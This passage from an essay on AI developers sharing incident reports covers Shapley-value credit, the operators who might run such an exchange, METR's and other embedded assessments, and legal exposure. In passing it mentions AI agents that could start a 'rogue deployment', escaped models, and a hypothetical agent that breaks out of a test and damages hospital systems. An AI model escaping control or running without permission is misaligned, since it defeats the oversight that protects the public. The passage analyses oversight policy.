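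An operator could also pass reports only to companies that file their own. A silent company would then get 0 instead of 5. But a company could still file something trivial and receive everyone else's best reports. To prevent this, the operator would need a way to judge the value of each contribution.

### Dividing the credit

Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen that companies that put a lot of data into MELLODDY did not get much out of it, while those that put in a little got more.

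The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit among the firms. Each firm's credit is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining one at a time.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, can each train a model alone. A's and B's models are worth 4 each, and C's is worth 2. A model trained by any two of the firms is worth 6, and one trained by all three is worth 9. If A joins first, it adds 4. B joins next and raises the value from 4 to 6, adding 2. C then raises it from 6 to 9, adding 3.

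| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **3.33** | **3.33** | **2.33** |

The three averages add up to 9, the value of the joint model. In general, firm $i$ in a group $N$ of $n$ firms gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

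Here $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained by the firms in $S$, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the firms in $S$ join before firm $i$.

A benefits from taking part even though its credit of 3.33 is less than the 4 it could achieve alone. Each firm gets a full copy of the model, worth 9, so A gains 5 and C gains 7. C gains the most although it contributes the least, which is what Buchanan complained about. The firms could correct this with payments based on the Shapley values. If they put 900,000 dollars into a common fund and paid it out in proportion to credit, A and B would each receive about 333,000 dollars and C about 233,000.

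The calculation quickly becomes expensive as the number of firms grows. Ten firms can form $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ coalitions, counting single firms and the full group, and each needs its own trained model. The firms would normally already have 11 of these models, one for each firm and one for the full group. Training the other 1,012 would cost about 5.5 million dollars at the average price of a MELLODDY training plan. Small coalitions would be cheaper, and the firms could estimate the result from a random sample of joining orders, but even a sample would require many extra training runs.

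Secure aggregation makes scoring even harder because it hides each company's contribution from the operator. Retraining the model without one company would show what that company had added, but could also expose its data.

Incident reports would be even harder to score, because their value lies in accidents that don't happen. Suppose two developers report the same fault, and either report alone would prevent an accident that would do 10 units of damage. Under the Shapley value, each developer gets credit for 5, but this ignores the second report's evidence that the fault is common. A simple minimum standard, such as a complete form and answers to follow-up questions, would probably work better than a score.

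### The bargains drug companies have made

Drug companies have mostly avoided scoring by settling the terms before they start.

CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery* describes MELLODDY as an EU-funded demonstration of technology that the partners planned to offer afterwards to the rest of the industry for a fee. Public funding made sense because no company could know beforehand whether such a large project would work, and every company could learn from the attempt.

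In the AI Structural Biology Network, companies choose which projects to join. According to Apheris, only those that take part in a project receive the resulting model, and they own its weights. This rule excludes companies that contribute nothing, but it doesn't distinguish between large and small contributors. Contracts separate what each company brought to the project from what the project created.

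Through TuneLab, one large company, Eli Lilly, gives many others access to its models in exchange for training on their data. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied when TuneLab launched in 2025, and that Lilly had accepted only about 50 by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants and assesses how rigorous their science is, so it judges contributors in advance instead of measuring each contribution afterwards.

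Drug companies support OpenFold even though it releases its models, code and training data publicly. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that the companies get early access to the models and can vote on research priorities. They also wanted an alternative to depending on Google. The project has used about $17 million of donated computing. Split 37 ways, as the article suggests, that is about $460,000 each.

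| Project | What companies contribute | What they get | Who else can use the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MELLODDY | Private data and staff time | The common trunk and a private head | Nobody, though the partners planned a paid service |
| AI Structural Biology Network | Private data and computing | Joint ownership of the model | Nobody outside the project |
| TuneLab | Data on which Lilly can train | Access to Lilly's models | Lilly and the other accepted companies |
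| OpenFold | Money, computing and advice | Early access and a vote | Everyone |

A large AI developer could copy TuneLab by offering its guardrail to smaller companies in return for training on the attacks they see. The small companies would get protection they could not build themselves, and the large developer would see attacks on products it does not sell. Google and OpenAI seem less likely to accept such an arrangement with each other, because one would have to depend on the other's model.

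The network's rule would suit a joint guardrail, because developers that did not contribute could buy or build another. It would work badly for urgent warnings, because if an operator withheld a warning about a jailbreak for biological weapons from a company that had filed no reports, the public would bear much of the risk. OpenFold's approach fits warnings better. Every developer would receive them, and contributors would get something extra, such as a say in which tests the group develops.

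### Four possible operators

Who runs such an exchange affects what companies will contribute. The table shows who would pay each kind of operator, who could check its work and who could stop it from publishing.

| Operator | Who pays | Who can audit it | Who can block publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology vendor | Members, perhaps with public funding | Members, who can hire experts to examine its code | Members, through their contracts |
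| Industry body | Members | Members | Members |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Legislators and public auditors | The government, and developers if their agreements allow it |
| Independent assessors | Mainly donors in METR's case; developers may supply computing | The developer sees the evidence; outsiders see what it lets them publish | Developers can remove confidential details, and sometimes whole subjects |

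A vendor is well suited to running joint training, because secure aggregation lets it combine the companies' updates without reading them. Apheris calls itself "neutral by design", and as a software company it has no drugs to promote. AI developers would have more trouble finding a neutral provider. MELLODDY could rent its servers from Amazon because Amazon was not one of the ten drug companies. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest cloud providers, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so a joint project might have to run on a participant's machines. A vendor would also need safety experts if it had to read and explain incident reports.

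The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement, a confidential channel and experience with the companies' lawyers. But its members fund it, so it would struggle to publish something that embarrassed them all. This matters little if the Forum only passes on jailbreaks, but more if outsiders have to trust its incident totals.

A government institute such as UK AISI does not depend on developers for its income, and its staff can understand a detailed report. But developers may worry that it would pass their reports to regulators, and companies in other countries may not trust it at all. AISI's own accident in July shows that an operator can make the kind of mistake it is meant to help others avoid, though its prompt public report should count in its favour.

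### What four rivals told METR

An independent assessor has already handled several rivals' secrets in one project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report about all four. Each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose.

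METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop. No single company could have reached this conclusion about the industry from its own records.

The companies could not veto the joint report. They received a draft a week before publication and could comment, but METR did not need their approval. In return, METR made large concessions:

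- A company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly defensible nor important to its main assessment.

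These terms probably made it easier for four rivals to join, but they also mean readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the rules and its smaller decisions.

An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

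### Assessors inside the companies

The newest arrangements put assessors inside one company at a time. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and work with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for six METR employees (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

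METR had by then spent two months at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

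Readers could not check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

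A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason would be weaker for many incident reports. Details of how Anthropic trains its models could help a rival train its own faster, but learning that a test partner had left an internet connection open would help the rival much less. So an assessor could probably pass on more about an accident than METR could publish about Anthropic's research.

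OpenAI set tighter limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves which staff may take part. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can, however, tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

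The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious flaw in a warning system for rivals, because they most need to hear about a new problem before the model goes on sale. The board committee can press OpenAI to fix a problem but has no obvious reason to tell Google about it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the project's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

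NPR reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at the safety group Nightingale had warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

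### How independent must the operator be?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

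These objections are strong if METR's job is to restrain Anthropic, but they matter less if its job is to carry warnings between companies, because an honest broker needs the members' trust more than power over them. Still, a rival could reasonably fear that an operator with friends at Anthropic would treat Anthropic more gently or accidentally reveal confidential information to it. A possible acquisition can create the same worry, since a company would hesitate to confide in an operator that its competitor might soon own. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than five billion dollars and that Goodfire declined.

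*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that assessors have few settled methods for judging whether people could lose control of AI, because the science is so young. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that the field can develop standards without relying on assessors' private judgment. A confidential exchange could work against this if companies used it as an excuse to publish less.

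METR would be a reasonable choice to start with, since four rivals have already trusted it and it is candid about its limits. The companies would need a separate agreement allowing METR to warn all of them about a failure at any one of them. METR might also have to keep this work apart from its public assessments, because companies tend to share more with an adviser than with an organization that may criticize them.

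### Reports as evidence in court

Even a trustworthy operator could not promise to keep reports secret. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can usually subpoena them from outsiders. A confidentiality agreement does not override a subpoena. A judge can restrict who reads the documents, but the opposing lawyers will normally see them.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers. The developer admits in a report to an honest broker that its sandbox was faulty. If the hospital sues, its lawyers could use the report to show that the developer was careless. The developer's own lawyers may therefore advise it to write less, or to write nothing.

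Receiving a report is risky too. If a second developer reads the warning, does nothing and then has the same accident, the victim can argue that the developer knew of the danger, so some lawyers might prefer that their clients not receive warnings.

American evidence rules offer companies limited protection. Plaintiffs generally cannot prove negligence by showing that a company later fixed the problem. This rule encourages repairs, but many courts do not apply it to the internal investigation that led to the repair.

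Cryptography can reduce what the operator holds. With a secure sum, for example, the operator would not have each developer's incident count and so could not hand it over. But the operator would still hold any written accounts of incidents, and each developer would still have its own records.

American medicine has a better model in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send analyses of their errors to approved patient safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses, but the original medical records remain available, so an injured patient can still sue. A similar safe harbour for AI could protect the report that a developer prepares for the exchange but not the underlying logs. Regulators could still investigate, though they may also have to give up some power to punish, as aviation regulators do for people who report mistakes.

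### Making reports compulsory

A law requiring every developer to report could solve the free-riding problem. In the earlier game, a company saved 3 by staying silent, so if a regulator fined silent companies more than 3, both companies would do better to report.

The regulator would not discover every hidden failure, so the fine would have to be larger. If the chance of discovery is $p$ and the fine is $F$, reporting pays when

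$$pF > 3$$

If the regulator discovers one in four hidden failures, the fine must exceed 12. Embedded assessors could raise the chance of discovery. Anthropic's Dario Amodei included incident reporting among their tasks in a September essay that Gyges quotes.

Mandatory reporting also keeps a developer from looking more dangerous than its competitors just because it alone reports its failures. Customers and journalists can then compare developers fairly, at least if the companies count incidents in the same way.

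A company that has to report every failure it finds may look less hard for them. Anthropic found its escaped models by searching its own records, and a law that punished it for what it found would discourage further searches. Lawyers would also write compulsory reports as cautiously as the law allowed. The law should therefore penalize companies for hiding incidents rather than for having them.

Reports of near misses are harder to compel because a regulator can rarely prove that someone noticed one. The most workable law would probably require reports of serious incidents and protect voluntary reports of everything else.

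Compulsory reports help other developers only if the authority shares what it learns from them. California's yearly summaries will be far too slow to warn a competitor that may be using a faulty sandbox today. A better law would require the authority, or an operator it appointed, to send every developer an anonymized warning within days.
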